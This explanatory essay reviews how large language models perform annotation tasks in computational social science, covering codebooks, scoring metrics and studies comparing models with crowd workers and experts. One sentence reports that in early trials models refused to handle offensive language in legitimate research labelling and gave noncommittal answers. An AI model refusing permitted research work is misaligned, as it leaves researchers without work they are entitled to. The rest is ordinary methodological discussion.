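# How well large language models perform computational social science tasks

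## What the tasks are and how a model is scored on them

Computational social science is the study of society through computational analysis of what people write and do. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?*, define the field to include both developing these methods and using them scientifically. Political scientists in the field trace ideology through speeches, psychologists look for empathy in online counselling, and historians extract events from old newspapers. In recent years many of them have used large language models for part of the reading. These models are trained on very large amounts of text and answer written instructions. Researchers disagree about how well the models do this work, partly because they mean different things by the tasks and the scores.

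Computational social scientists need labelled text because their statistical analyses need variables, such as whether a newspaper article reports a riot. Someone has to read each article and assign it a label, which social scientists call coding, and the work is slow. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, estimate that a traditional project spends about a year winning a grant, six months writing the coding rules and six more applying them. Older software helped only in part, because supervised classifiers need many hand-labelled examples, and unsupervised methods, which need none, can return groupings that nobody can interpret. Ziems and colleagues write that the supply of data has limited which theories researchers could test. A model that can label text from written instructions would remove much of that limit.

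### One incident, from codebook to statistic

A codebook defines each label, sets its boundaries and gives coders rules for applying it. A good example is the codebook for the BFRS dataset on political violence in Pakistan. *Measuring political violence in Pakistan* (Bueno de Mesquita, Fair and colleagues, 2014) describes how a team in Lahore went through the daily issues of *The Dawn*, the country's main English-language newspaper, from January 1988 to November 2011. The team recorded 28,731 incidents, noting the place, date, casualties, party responsible and type of violence for each.

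Two of the types, riots and violent political demonstrations, are similar. The codebook defines a riot as a violent clash between sizeable groups, or a single informal crowd that turns violent. Neither side may be a state force. A violent political demonstration is a crowd mobilised over a political event, with violence at some point, whether the crowd or the police started it. Peaceful protest has no label because the dataset covers only violence and threats of violence.

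In one incident in the data, a group of Shia schoolboys demonstrated for the release of a student whom the Rangers, a paramilitary force, had detained after an earlier disturbance. They talked with the police and were about to disperse when they met Rangers at a barricade. Scuffles and firing followed, and without this violence the incident would not have been coded.

Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, turned this codebook into a prompt. It first tells the model to act as an expert political scientist, sort news stories from Pakistan and use only the labels provided. It then lists twelve labels, each with a short definition and, in most cases, notes on what the label includes and excludes, plus one example that fits and one that does not. The text to be coded follows. Here it is a short summary by the original coders, because the newspaper stories were unobtainable. The prompt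 ends with a reminder to return only the label.

Mistral-7B, a small open model, returned "violent political demonstration" and then, against instructions, an explanation. A simple program matched the start of the output to the list of valid labels and discarded the rest. The label fits the definition well enough, because there was a political demand, a crowd and a clash with a state force. But a coder could also defend the riot label. The entry for riots has an exception under which two or more clashes around a single event, with police involved, count as a riot, and the coder could treat the earlier disturbance and the fight at the barricade as two such clashes.

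The researcher then counts the labels, which may number in the thousands. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues plot yearly casualties per head in each of Pakistan's four main provinces, with riots and violent political demonstrations combined in a single series. Confusing those two categories would not change the plot, but it would matter in a study of riots alone. Coding the schoolboys' clash as police violence against civilians would remove it from the series. The effect of coding errors therefore depends on the statistic the researcher builds from the labels, and also on the pattern of the errors. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, warn that random errors typically weaken the relationships a regression finds, while errors that lean in one direction can mislead however large the sample is.

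### Prompting and training

The model was given the schoolboys' text zero-shot, with instructions in the prompt but no set of labelled texts to learn from. Halterman and Keith liken this to handing a human coder the codebook and asking for labels straight away. In few-shot use, the prompt also includes a handful of texts with their correct labels, as if the coder could look over some finished work first. Neither method changes the model itself. The distinction between them is blurred because many codebooks, including this one, already contain sample sentences under their labels.

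To make a fine-tuned classifier, a researcher trains a model on labelled examples of the task, which changes its weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output. The model is usually a small one from an earlier generation, such as BERT, with an added component that can only output one of the permitted labels, but researchers can fine-tune large models too. Fine-tuning requires more labelling than prompting, which needs labels only to check the results. The training portion of the Pakistan data alone has 20,978 coded incidents.

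### Gold labels and scores

Scoring a coder requires gold labels, which are the labels a researcher treats as correct. Experts usually produce them by applying the codebook to a sample of the texts. Fang and colleagues advise keeping that sample out of the prompt and any training data, since otherwise the score will overstate how well the model performs.

Gold labels can be wrong. When Halterman and Keith checked small samples from three datasets by hand, they disagreed with the official label in 4, 10 and 8 per cent of cases. When a model's answer differs from the gold label, the model may be wrong, the human may be wrong, or the text and the rule may allow both answers. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) stress this last possibility in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. The formulas below treat the gold label as correct.

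In this invented example, a researcher has gold labels for 200 incidents and a model has coded the same incidents. The table's rows show the gold labels, and its columns show the model's labels.

| Gold label | Model: demonstration | Model: riot | Model: threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent demonstration | 114 | 6 | 0 | 120 |
| Riot | 5 | 65 | 0 | 70 |
| Threat of violence | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
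| Total | 125 | 74 | 1 | 200 |

Accuracy is the share of texts on which the two agree:

accuracy = matching labels / all texts = (114 + 65 + 1) / 200 = 0.90

That looks like a good coder. Yet the model found one threat of violence out of ten.

Macro-F1 brings this out. For any one label, let TP be the texts that carry it in both codings, FP those that only the model gave it, and FN those that carry it only in the gold coding. Then

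F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all labels. For demonstrations F1 is 228/245, or 0.93. For riots it is 130/144, or 0.90. For threats it is 2/11, or 0.18. The average is 0.67, a long way below the accuracy, because ten threats now weigh as much as 120 demonstrations.

Cohen's kappa corrects for lucky agreement. If A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement to expect from two coders who used each label as often as these two did but assigned them at random, then

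kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C)

C is the gold share of each label times the model's share, summed over the labels: 0.60 × 0.625 + 0.35 × 0.37 + 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.505. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or 0.80.

Kappa does little to reveal the problem here either. Its correction for chance agreement matters most when one label dominates. If 95 per cent of texts were demonstrations, a model that answered "demonstration" every time would have an accuracy of 0.95 and a kappa of zero. But kappa does not weight labels equally, so if a model handles two common labels well, failing on a rarer third lowers its kappa only slightly. Threats make up 5 per cent of the gold labels but only 0.5 per cent of the model's, so anyone using the model's labels to estimate how common threats are would get a figure ten times too low.

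Macro-F1 can change a lot with a single prediction when a label is rare. Correctly identifying one more threat would raise macro-F1 by about 0.05, but accuracy by only 0.005. Scores for each label, along with the number of texts each score is based on, are more useful than any average.

Real results can resemble the invented ones. Halterman and Keith tested Mistral-7B on news stories from the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States. They report an F1 of 0.78 for the label "protest", which had 647 texts, and 0.04 for "demonstration", which had 17. The average F1 over all labels was 0.65 when weighted by the number of texts, and the macro average was 0.32.

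Many studies report Krippendorff's alpha instead of kappa. Like kappa, it corrects for chance agreement, but it can also handle more than two coders and missing labels. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance from the overall mix of labels.

### What "structured" and "domain knowledge" can mean

It is common to hear that models do well on structured tasks and badly on tasks that need domain knowledge. Both terms are slippery.

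"Structured" may describe a task's labels, as in sorting film reviews into positive and negative, where the labels are a closed set and well understood. It may also describe the output. Fang and colleagues use "structured output" for forcing a model's answer into a fixed format such as JSON, a plain-text layout of named fields, so that a program can read off, say, a whole number from 0 to 2. People also sometimes call a task structured because the text alone contains everything needed to answer it.

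A task can have one of these properties and lack the others. Event extraction causes the most confusion. The coder turns a passage into a record with fields for an event's place, time, cause and participants. This highly structured output doesn't make the task easy. Early models did poorly on it, and Ziems and colleagues list specialised parsing schemes of this sort among the field's particular difficulties. From here on, "structured task" means a task whose labels form a closed set, have their everyday meanings, and can be assigned from the text alone.

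Domain knowledge also comes in two kinds, and the Pakistan project needed both. One is knowledge of an expert's definition. The codebook takes its definition of terrorism from American law and adds that an attack whose main target is a police checkpoint does not qualify, even if civilians are hurt. Coders would have to learn this rule from the codebook even if they had lived in Karachi all their lives, and they could apply it without knowing anything about the city.

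The other kind is knowledge of facts about a field, a place or a period. On 1 December 1995 *The Dawn* reported that armed youths pursued by police had taken refuge in a private school. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues explain that their coder in Lahore, who had been reading consecutive days of the paper, would have recognised this as a clash between the state and activists of the MQM, a party whose militias the government was then fighting. A second team in Chicago, which coded randomly chosen weeks as a check, could not have inferred the party's involvement, whatever definitions it was given. A researcher can paste a definition into a prompt, but these facts must be in the coder's memory or come from other documents. Tasks that need either kind of knowledge are domain-knowledge-heavy, and it helps to identify which kind is missing in each case.

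### Background and systematized concepts

*Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001), the standard account in political science, explains why an expert's definition can differ from the ordinary one. It separates four levels, from top to bottom. The background concept is the whole range of meanings that people attach to a word such as "democracy". The systematized concept is the specific version that a researcher or group of researchers adopts, usually with an explicit definition. The indicators are the procedures for scoring cases, and the scores are what those procedures produce. In the schoolboys example, the background concept is everything that "riot" or "demonstration" might mean, the systematized concept is the codebook's definition, the indicator is the prompted model, and the score is the label it returned.

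Adcock and Collier give the triangle as an example of a background concept that leaves little room for choice. Democracy is at the other extreme, and a researcher has to pick a version of it and argue for that version. Adcock and Collier call measurement valid when the scores capture the systematized concept, which is the version the researcher picked. Whether that concept was a good choice is an important but separate question.

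Protest is more like democracy than like a triangle, in that its definition is open to dispute. Halterman and Keith compared how it is defined in four codebooks in real use: ACE, from a programme for extracting information from text; ACLED, a widely used conflict dataset; CAMEO, a scheme for coding events by machine; and CCC, the Crowd Counting Consortium.

| Codebook | Smallest protest | Violence by protesters | Labour strikes |
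|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | "a large number" of people | Included | Included |
| ACLED | Three people | Excluded | Excluded |
| CAMEO | One person, by implication | Separate subclass for riots | Subclass of protest |
| CCC | No limit | Included | Not coded |

If a group of angry young people smashed shop windows, the event would not count as a protest under ACLED's definition but would under the Consortium's, and in the Pakistan data it would probably be coded as a riot. None of these classifications is more accurate than the others, since each project had its own purpose. But a model that codes by a general sense of the word "protest" cannot match all three.

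The prompt determines how much of the systematized concept reaches the coder. Halterman and Keith distinguish prompts that give only the label, prompts with a dictionary definition, and prompts with a stipulative definition, which an expert has written for the study at hand. They also divide coding errors into operationalization errors, which come from applying a definition badly, and conceptualization errors, which come from an incomplete definition and occur even when the coder applies it perfectly.

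In a small example from education research, Fang and colleagues had a model rate how specific students' study goals were, from 0 to 2. Their first prompt named specificity without defining it. On ten conversations, the model matched the expert three times and scored too high the other seven, for an alpha of 0.222. The model justified one high score by calling the goal "specific, measurable, and actionable", qualities familiar from everyday advice about setting goals, but the expert's rubric covered only specificity. After several revisions of the prompt, including a fuller definition, alpha reached 0.894.

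## The view that models now code texts as well as trained people

Some researchers now hold that a recent model given a clear codebook codes texts about as reliably as an attentive person using the same one. When the model and the person choose different labels, these researchers often attribute the difference to the text or the rule rather than the model. Their evidence comes from studies that compared models directly with people, starting in 2023 with crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks) and soon after with experts.

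### From crowd workers to experts

Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, used 6,183 texts, made up of tweets and news articles about content moderation (the screening of posts by social media platforms) and tweets by members of the US Congress. The researchers trained political science students, who labelled the texts for relevance, topic, stance on Section 230 (a US law central to content moderation) and two sets of frames, one with fourteen labels. They then gave the same codebook to crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and to ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5.

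Measured against the students' labels, ChatGPT's accuracy was on average about 25 percentage points higher than the crowd workers'. Each ChatGPT label cost about a third of a cent, a thirtieth of the cost of a crowd worker's label. But ChatGPT's accuracy on relevance, a yes-or-no question, ranged from 83 per cent for the congressional tweets to 59 per cent for a new set of moderation tweets from 2023.

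Newer models do better on similar material. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on tweets from the same project, with two examples per label in the prompt. On relevance, the six models from companies other than OpenAI stayed above 83 per cent even when one prompt contained a thousand tweets. ChatGPT had scored 70 per cent on moderation tweets from the same period, without examples and with one tweet at a time.

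Gilardi and colleagues also measured consistency. Two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label 91 per cent of the time at the default setting and 97 per cent at a less random one. Two trained students agreed 79 per cent of the time, and two crowd workers 56 per cent. These figures don't show that ChatGPT coded better than the students, because a model can repeat the same mistake in every run. Nor could any coder have scored higher than the students on accuracy, because the students' labels were the gold standard. The accuracy figures also cover only texts on which both students agreed, which leaves out many of the hardest cases.

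A fair comparison between models and trained people needs gold labels that come from neither. *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages* (Törnberg, 2023) used party membership, which is a matter of record. GPT-4, crowd workers and two political scientists, neither a specialist in American politics, guessed the party of the US senator who had posted each of 500 tweets. The tweets came from the two months before the 2020 election, half from each party. GPT-4 was more accurate than every individual person and than the crowd's most common answer.

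*Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* (Törnberg 2024) reported a larger version of an earlier study, with three experts with doctorates, ten more countries and two classifiers trained on 10,000 messages per country. GPT-4 coded 93.4 per cent of the American tweets correctly. The experts averaged 83.0 per cent, or 86.0 per cent by majority vote, and a fine-tuned BERT model reached 80.8 per cent. GPT-4 also had the highest accuracy in the other ten countries, though its lead over the classifiers was not always statistically significant. The study used human coders only for the United States.

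One tweet in the American set marked Down Syndrome Awareness Month. Two of the three experts and eight of the ten crowd workers thought a Democrat had written it. GPT-4 correctly answered "Republican" and, when asked why, linked the subject to opposition to abortion. Törnberg warns that such explanations may be rationalisations after the fact. Still, the example suggests that GPT-4 could draw on political knowledge not stated in the text. But guessing a party is an unusual coding task because the answer is a fact about the author and the coder has no definition to apply, so a model could excel at it and still misapply a codebook.

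Heseltine and Clemm von Hohenberg (2024) tested more typical variables in *Large language models as a substitute for human experts*. GPT-4 and experts coded tweets and news articles from the United States, Chile, Germany and Italy for whether each text was political, how negative it was, its sentiment and its ideology. GPT-4 labelled up to 95 per cent of texts correctly. It did worse on long articles and very slightly worse in languages other than English. Classifiers trained on GPT-4's labels gave almost the same results as classifiers trained on the experts' labels. Disagreement between several GPT-4 runs helped to identify difficult texts, and accuracy rose further when an expert settled those cases.

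### Fourteen studies coded again

Nakamura and colleagues make the most ambitious case for the view, and they don't assume that human labels are correct. They call models and people "observationally equivalent" if models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, and if both have trouble with the same texts.

Three doctoral students took thirteen articles from three leading political science journals and added a fourteenth study because they expected it to be difficult. From each they chose one concept, such as negative campaigning or advice on how to rule in medieval handbooks for princes, and drew 100 texts at random. They labelled every text yes or no themselves, using only the codebook, without training sessions or discussing cases. Thirteen models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 (released in April 2026), coded the same texts from the same codebooks.

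The doctoral students' agreement ranged from an alpha of 0.87 on negative campaigning to −0.02 on emotive rhetoric in parliament. The averages below are for two groups of seven studies each and leave out Mistral-7B, the oldest model, which did worse than the rest.

| Studies | Alpha among the students | Alpha between each model and the students |
|---|---|---|
| Higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
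| Lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The first row is the better evidence for the view. An alpha of 0.28 is below the usual standards for content analysis, so a model that matches it has matched poor coding. The low figures are partly statistical. In four studies, fewer than 14 per cent of the labels were positive, and alpha stayed below 0.45 even though the students agreed more than 85 per cent of the time. This does not explain the result for emotive rhetoric, where the students agreed on only 53 per cent of the texts, about what coin tosses would produce. In one of those texts, a minister thanks a fellow member for an effective campaign, and the codebook has no rule on whether parliamentary courtesy counts as emotion.

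To see where the disagreements occurred, Nakamura and colleagues set aside one student at a time and checked whether the other two agreed. In the studies with higher human agreement, the models matched the student set aside on 89 per cent of texts where the other two agreed and 66 per cent where they split. In the remaining studies, the figures were 81 and 65 per cent. When two students split on a yes-or-no question, the third student's answer decides the majority, so the models matched the majority on about two-thirds of the texts that divided the students.

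The models also disagreed with one another more on those texts. The measure here is Gini impurity. If p is the share of models that answer yes, then

Gini impurity = 2p(1 − p)

which is zero when all the models agree and 0.5 when they divide evenly. In the studies with higher human agreement it averaged 0.075 on texts where the students were unanimous and 0.250 where they split. Two dissenters among thirteen models would give 0.26, so even on the contested texts the models were, on average, far from evenly divided. For six of the seven open models in a further test, rewording the prompt also changed more labels on the texts that divided people. Surface features explained little of this. Rare words, negation and hedging did not reliably predict disagreement, and length did so only for the students. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the difficulty lies in how a passage meets a particular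 rule.

To test whether better rules would reduce disagreement, one of the three students rewrote the codebook for Schub's study of the advice that American officials gave during Cold War crises, in which coders separate political from military content. The new version had clearer definitions, explicit rules for inclusion and exclusion, and guidance on mixed cases. Alpha among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the students. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

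The students were coding those texts for a second time, and one of them had written the new rules, so practice may account for some of their gain. Nakamura and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment with 165 crowd workers. They randomly assigned each worker to one study, or to the revised Cold War codebook, and each worker coded 20 texts. Gini impurity among the workers was 0.42 under the old Cold War codebook and 0.29 under the new one. Their agreement with the students rose from 60 to 66 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance.

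Crowd workers were still weaker coders than the models. Across the fourteen studies, their alpha with the students averaged 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models on the same texts, and the models agreed more closely with the students in eleven studies. Both averages are low because half of the 20 texts in each study were those on which the models had disagreed most.

Arias's study of which governments present climate change as a security threat in United Nations speeches was chosen as a hard case. The term for this, climate securitization, is probably rare in training data, and even scholars of international relations find it difficult to define. But the students agreed on it more than on eight of the other concepts, with an alpha of 0.43. On the 20 texts that the crowd also coded, the models' average alpha with the students was 0.36, slightly above their average for all fourteen studies.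 The crowd workers' alpha was 0.02, barely better than chance.

Some climate speeches remained contested. In one, a speaker for the Maldives calls climate change a danger to the country's existence but mentions neither conflict nor the Security Council. Nakamura and colleagues refined this codebook too, reviewed 200 randomly chosen passages and still found 24 that they thought a careful coder could label either way. When they reran a regression relating security language to the kind of state speaking and let such passages take either label, the sign of an estimated coefficient could change. Choosing between a human coder and a model cannot fix a result that depends on cases the codebook leaves open.

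### What a mismatch with a human label means

Careful people often disagree when they apply the same codebook. Recent models disagree with people at about the same rate, and mostly on the same texts. Clearer rules reduce disagreement among people and among capable models. On this view, the most likely explanation for the disagreements is that the text or the rule allows more than one label. A mismatch with one person's label is then weak evidence that the model is wrong, because another careful person might have chosen the model's label. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that there is "little empirical basis for preferring attentive human coding on annotation quality alone".

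Some mismatches are human mistakes. Ziems and colleagues rechecked 50 apparent errors in emotion labelling and judged that at least 18 of the texts had the wrong gold label. In more than a third of these cases, then, the model would have been marked wrong for a correct or at least defensible answer. Halterman and Keith's hand checks found lower rates of wrong labels, but they sampled whole datasets, and wrong labels are naturally more common among a good model's apparent errors.

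The source of the gold labels can reverse a ranking, as Törnberg's figures show. Measured against the senators' actual parties, GPT-4 made fewer than half as many errors as the experts' majority vote. If the parties had been unknown, and the experts' vote had served as the gold label, as it would for most social science concepts, the vote would have scored 100 per cent by definition. GPT-4 could have scored at most 92.6 per cent, and only if all its mistakes fell on tweets that the experts also got wrong.

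Human disagreement therefore limits the score that any coder can reach. Suppose two people answer a yes-or-no question about many texts, and each is wrong on a share e of them, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

If two people make mistakes independently and agree on 80 per cent of texts, each is wrong on about 11 per cent. A flawless model would then score only 89 per cent against one person's labels, and about 96 per cent against the majority label of three such people. These limits are lower if people tend to make the same mistakes, because two people who are wrong together still count as agreeing.

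Agreement of around 80 per cent is realistic. In the content moderation data, Pipal and colleagues report that the two trained assistants disagreed on between 6 and 21 per cent of labels, depending on the task, with a kappa of 0.88 for relevance and 0.63 for stance. Nakamura and colleagues found that alpha was 0.08 higher on average when they scored models against the majority of their three students than against individual students. But a majority vote can erase a reasonable minority reading, so some researchers prefer to keep every coder's label.

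### Objections and replies

All fourteen tasks have yes-or-no answers, whereas many real codebooks have a dozen labels or more. Most of the original studies' codebooks were unpublished, so Nakamura and colleagues had GPT-5.5 draft new ones from the articles, with definitions of no more than ten words, and then checked and corrected the drafts. GPT-5.5 was also one of the thirteen coders. Instructions drafted by a model may suit models, and such short definitions may omit the distinctions that make a concept difficult.

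They replied by repeating the exercise with three detailed codebooks by other researchers. The first is for sorting sentences from British manifestos into economic policy, social policy or neither, and the second is for identifying nostalgia in European manifestos. The third is Halterman and Keith's version of the twelve-label Pakistan codebook. The table gives alpha on 100 texts for each codebook.

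| Task | Original coders with each other | Strong models with the original coders |
|---|---|---|
| Policy area, 3 labels | 0.45 | About 0.44 |
| Nostalgia, 2 labels | 0.56 | 0.54 to 0.57 |
| Violence in Pakistan, 12 labels | Only one label per incident | 0.64 to 0.67 |

This answers much of the objection for the strongest models, though weaker ones did not always reach these levels. On the Pakistan incidents, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed more closely with the original labels than the three students did, whose alpha with those labels was 0.46. However, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues described the dataset in print about a decade before these two models came out, so the models may have been trained on its incidents and labels (contamination). Agreement also does not establish whether a model follows the written definitions or relies on its ordinary sense of the labels. Halterman and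 Keith test this separately.

The human coders are another weak point. They had a stake in the result, were not specialists in most of the topics and had none of the training coding teams normally receive. Nakamura and colleagues accept that a trained team would probably agree more often, and they write that their comparison does not show "how LLMs compare with trained expert coders". The study therefore supports only the claim that LLMs code as well as attentive political scientists who have nothing but a codebook to guide them.

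Nakamura and colleagues checked their own labels against other people's. In three of the studies, the original researchers had coded the same concept by hand, and the students disagreed with those labels no more than they disagreed with each other. Nakamura and colleagues also recruited five specialists with doctorates, two for the climate speeches and three for a study of fiscal policy conditions in World Bank loans. Each specialist coded 20 texts, ten on which the models agreed most and ten on which they agreed least.

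The specialists agreed with each other on 93 per cent of the texts that were easy for the models, and with the models on 90 per cent. On the contested texts, these figures fell to 60 and 56 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance. The three students agreed with each other at the same rates as the specialists did, so expertise did not settle the contested cases. However, five people and 40 texts are a small basis for a general claim, and the specialists had to use the same brief codebooks as the other coders, when in their own research they could have written a fuller definition.

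That restriction matters for the last objection, which is that shared error can look just like shared ambiguity. If a codebook leaves out part of an expert's definition, people and models who rely on it may hesitate over the same texts, or agree on the wrong label with complete confidence. Nakamura and colleagues reply that the truth about such concepts is rarely observable, and that they offer agreement as one piece of evidence for validity, which is how researchers have long used human coding. The specialists' 90 per cent agreement with the models on the easy texts also suggests that the models were not misapplying the codebooks on a large scale.

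Coders' accuracy in applying the codebooks cannot show that the codebooks were right, and the climate study gives a reason for doubt. Arias defines securitization as the language of existential threat together with an indication that the matter belongs to the Security Council. Under the codebook that the students, specialists, crowd workers and models all used, a speaker who linked climate change to conflict or instability met the definition even without mentioning the Council. Arias's own statistical method had a similar gap, since most of the passages it picked out do not mention the Council's jurisdiction either. Every coder could have applied the codebook perfectly and still measured something broader than the concept Arias defined.

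## The view that models fail where experts define the categories

A less favourable view, as old as the first comparisons with crowd workers, is that models label texts well when the labels have their everyday meanings and badly when experts have defined them for their own purposes. Such failures would matter a great deal to social scientists, since much of their work is defining concepts and then measuring them. The evidence that shaped this view comes from Ziems and colleagues, who released their results in 2023 and published them in 2024. Their scores are out of date, since GPT-4 was the newest model they tested and *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) covers models several generations newer. But their explanation of the scores is still the natural place to start.

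### Twenty-five tasks from six fields

Ziems and colleagues surveyed what researchers in history, literature, linguistics, political science, psychology and sociology do with text, then chose English datasets to represent those uses. In 20 of the resulting 25 tasks, the model assigns labels or fills in a record, and in the other five it writes free text. Of the 20, ten concern single utterances such as tweets, six conversations, and four longer documents such as news articles.

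They tested FLAN, a set of open models in six sizes from 80 million to 20 billion parameters, and OpenAI models ranging from early GPT-3 models to GPT-4. The abstract gives the total as 13 models, but the results table has columns for 14.

For each task, the author who knew it best wrote a prompt, usually a multiple-choice question with lettered options. GPT-3.5 then paraphrased the prompt four times, and each score is an average over the five wordings. Nobody tuned the prompts for accuracy, because they were meant to approximate what a social scientist without AI training might write. In early trials, the models gave noncommittal answers, refused to deal with offensive language or went beyond the labels provided. The guidelines for the final prompts therefore included an instruction to choose an option even when uncertain, and the software biased the output towards the permitted letters.

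Each test used at most 500 texts, sampled by label. Sample sizes such as 498 texts for six labels suggest that every label had an equal share, which is rare in real collections. As a baseline, Ziems and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, on each task's training data and averaged three runs. The baseline scores roughly indicate how much of the coders' labelling a model can learn from the texts.

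### The scores

The table gives macro-F1 out of 100 for the best prompted model on each task, and kappa against the gold labels. For stance, the kappa is for GPT-3.5, which scored 72.0.

| Task | Labels | Best prompted model | Random guessing | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 2 | 77.4 | 50.0 | 81.6 | 0.55 |
| Stance | 3 | 76.0 | 33.3 | 36.1 | 0.58 |
| Emotion | 6 | 70.8 | 16.7 | 71.6 | 0.65 |
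| Empathy | 3 | 35.9 | 33.3 | 71.6 | 0.04 |
| Dialect features | 23 | 32.9 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| Implicit hate | 6 | 32.3 | 16.7 | 62.5 | 0.20 |
| Event arguments | – | 23.0 | – | 65.1 | – |

These figures slightly overstate the models' performance, because Ziems and colleagues picked the best model for each task by its test score. FLAN-UL2, the largest open model, came first on misinformation, emotion and dialect, and GPT-4 came first on stance and event arguments. Prompted models beat the fine-tuned baseline on only five of the 19 tasks that had one, and on three of those five the baseline scored near or below chance.

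Macro-F1 is hard to compare across tasks because guessing scores higher when there are fewer labels. The best model scored about the same on dialect as on empathy, but its dialect score was ten times what guessing would produce, while its empathy score was barely above the guessing level. Kappa allows a fairer comparison. It was at least 0.40 on eight of the 17 tasks for which Ziems and colleagues calculated it, between 0.20 and 0.38 on four, and below 0.20 on five. On misinformation, the model's kappa was 0.55, higher than the 0.51 the dataset's creators had reported between human coders.

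Ziems and colleagues concluded from these figures that a model could be one of several coders on the eight stronger tasks, with the majority deciding the label. They thought social scientists might not want to use a model at all on the five weakest. A preprint by Ziems and colleagues also suggested that 70 per cent accuracy might be enough for some low-stakes analyses of whole populations.

### Everyday words and expert words

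Ziems and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the nature of the tasks. Some tasks have an objective answer, as when fact-checkers have already ruled on the news article behind a headline. Others have labels with "explicit colloquial definitions in the pretraining data", the text from which a model first learns language. People often use words like "anger", and they often argue online about politicians such as Donald Trump, the subject of every tweet in the stance test.

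Several of the weak tasks use labels from expert-built taxonomies. Some labels are technical terms that may be rare in a model's training data, such as "copula omission", which means leaving out a form of "to be". Others are ordinary words with a specialised meaning. In a taxonomy of persuasion strategies, for example, "scarcity" covers a request for free pizza from someone who hasn't had a meal in two days. A model could easily miss this meaning if its training data used the word mainly in the context of economics or advertising.

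Empathy is perhaps the clearest case. The dataset comes from TalkLife, an online peer-support community, and its coding scheme divides empathy into reacting emotionally, interpreting the other person's feelings and exploring their situation. Ziems and colleagues tested only exploration. A reply is labelled strong exploration if it contains specific questions, weak exploration if its questions are general, and no exploration otherwise. In one exchange, a user has spent the day staring at screens, too hurt to do anything. Another user replies that they wish they even had the will to play games, and that their own problem is excessive daydreaming. Many readers would find some empathy in this reply, but it contains no question, so its gold label is "no exploration". A coder who relied on the ordinary idea of empathy could fully understand both messages and still get the label wrong.

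On this view, a model learns what words mean from an enormous amount of ordinary writing. A prompt supplies the expert's labels, perhaps with a one-line definition of each, which is very little information by comparison. The model therefore does well when the expert's meaning matches the common one, but uses the common meaning even when the two differ. Its mistakes should then favour the more familiar label instead of being spread evenly, which does more harm to a statistical analysis. The worst case would be a concept that a researcher has only just defined, because no training text could contain it.

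Ziems and colleagues mention other difficulties that often come with expert taxonomies. A taxonomy may have dozens of labels, as in a task that sorts film characters into 72 tropes such as the coward and the casanova. The labels may form a hierarchy, so that one choice restricts the next. Norms and political language also change, so a model trained on older text may misread a breaking event.

### "Stereotype" in place of "white grievance"

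The best evidence for this argument comes from the implicit hate task, because there Ziems and colleagues looked at which wrong labels the models chose. ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) built the dataset for *Latent Hatred*. They collected tweets from the accounts of American hate groups and filtered out openly abusive language, which left tweets that were largely coded or indirect. They sorted the hateful tweets into six categories: white grievance, incitement to violence, inferiority language, irony, stereotypes and misinformation, and threats and intimidation.

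White grievance covers resentment of a minority's supposed privileges and claims that the majority are the real victims of racism. In one example, a Twitter user asks whether Black lives matter and white lives don't, and calls this racist. A stereotype must associate a group with negative attributes. The user complains about the treatment of white people but assigns no trait to Black people, so under these definitions the tweet is a grievance.

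GPT-3.5 tended to miss this distinction, choosing the stereotype label in 64 per cent of its errors on the task. Ziems and colleagues examined 50 errors and found that the models applied the label to almost any text that mentioned a social group. Of the texts wrongly labelled as stereotypes, 86 per cent contained a word for such a group. The models also missed strong cues to other categories, such as the phrase "kill white people", which in these tweets signals grievance. Avoiding the error required social or political knowledge in only two of the 50 cases and a sense of humour in six. In five, the model had chosen a second category that also applied.

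This looks very much like a model using a loose, everyday idea of stereotyping in place of the expert's. But the prompt for this task, included in a preprint by Ziems and colleagues, gives a short definition of every option in brackets, including one of white grievance close to the wording above. The dialect prompt in the same preprint gives a sample sentence for each grammatical feature. Unfamiliarity with the terms therefore can't be the whole explanation. Either the models did not apply the definitions properly, or a single line was too little to convey the category.

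People struggled with the short definitions too. When ElSherief and colleagues gave the six categories to crowd workers, agreement was below 30 per cent. They then hired three research assistants and trained them on seven small batches of tweets, settling disagreements after each batch. The assistants reached a kappa of 0.61 on the next 150 tweets and 0.55 in a check halfway through the work. The best prompted model had a kappa of 0.20 against their labels. The assistants had probably learned things in those discussions that the written definitions left out. If so, some of the models' mistakes were what Halterman and Keith call conceptualization errors. This fits the view that expert categories are hard, but part of the difficulty may come from the instructions.

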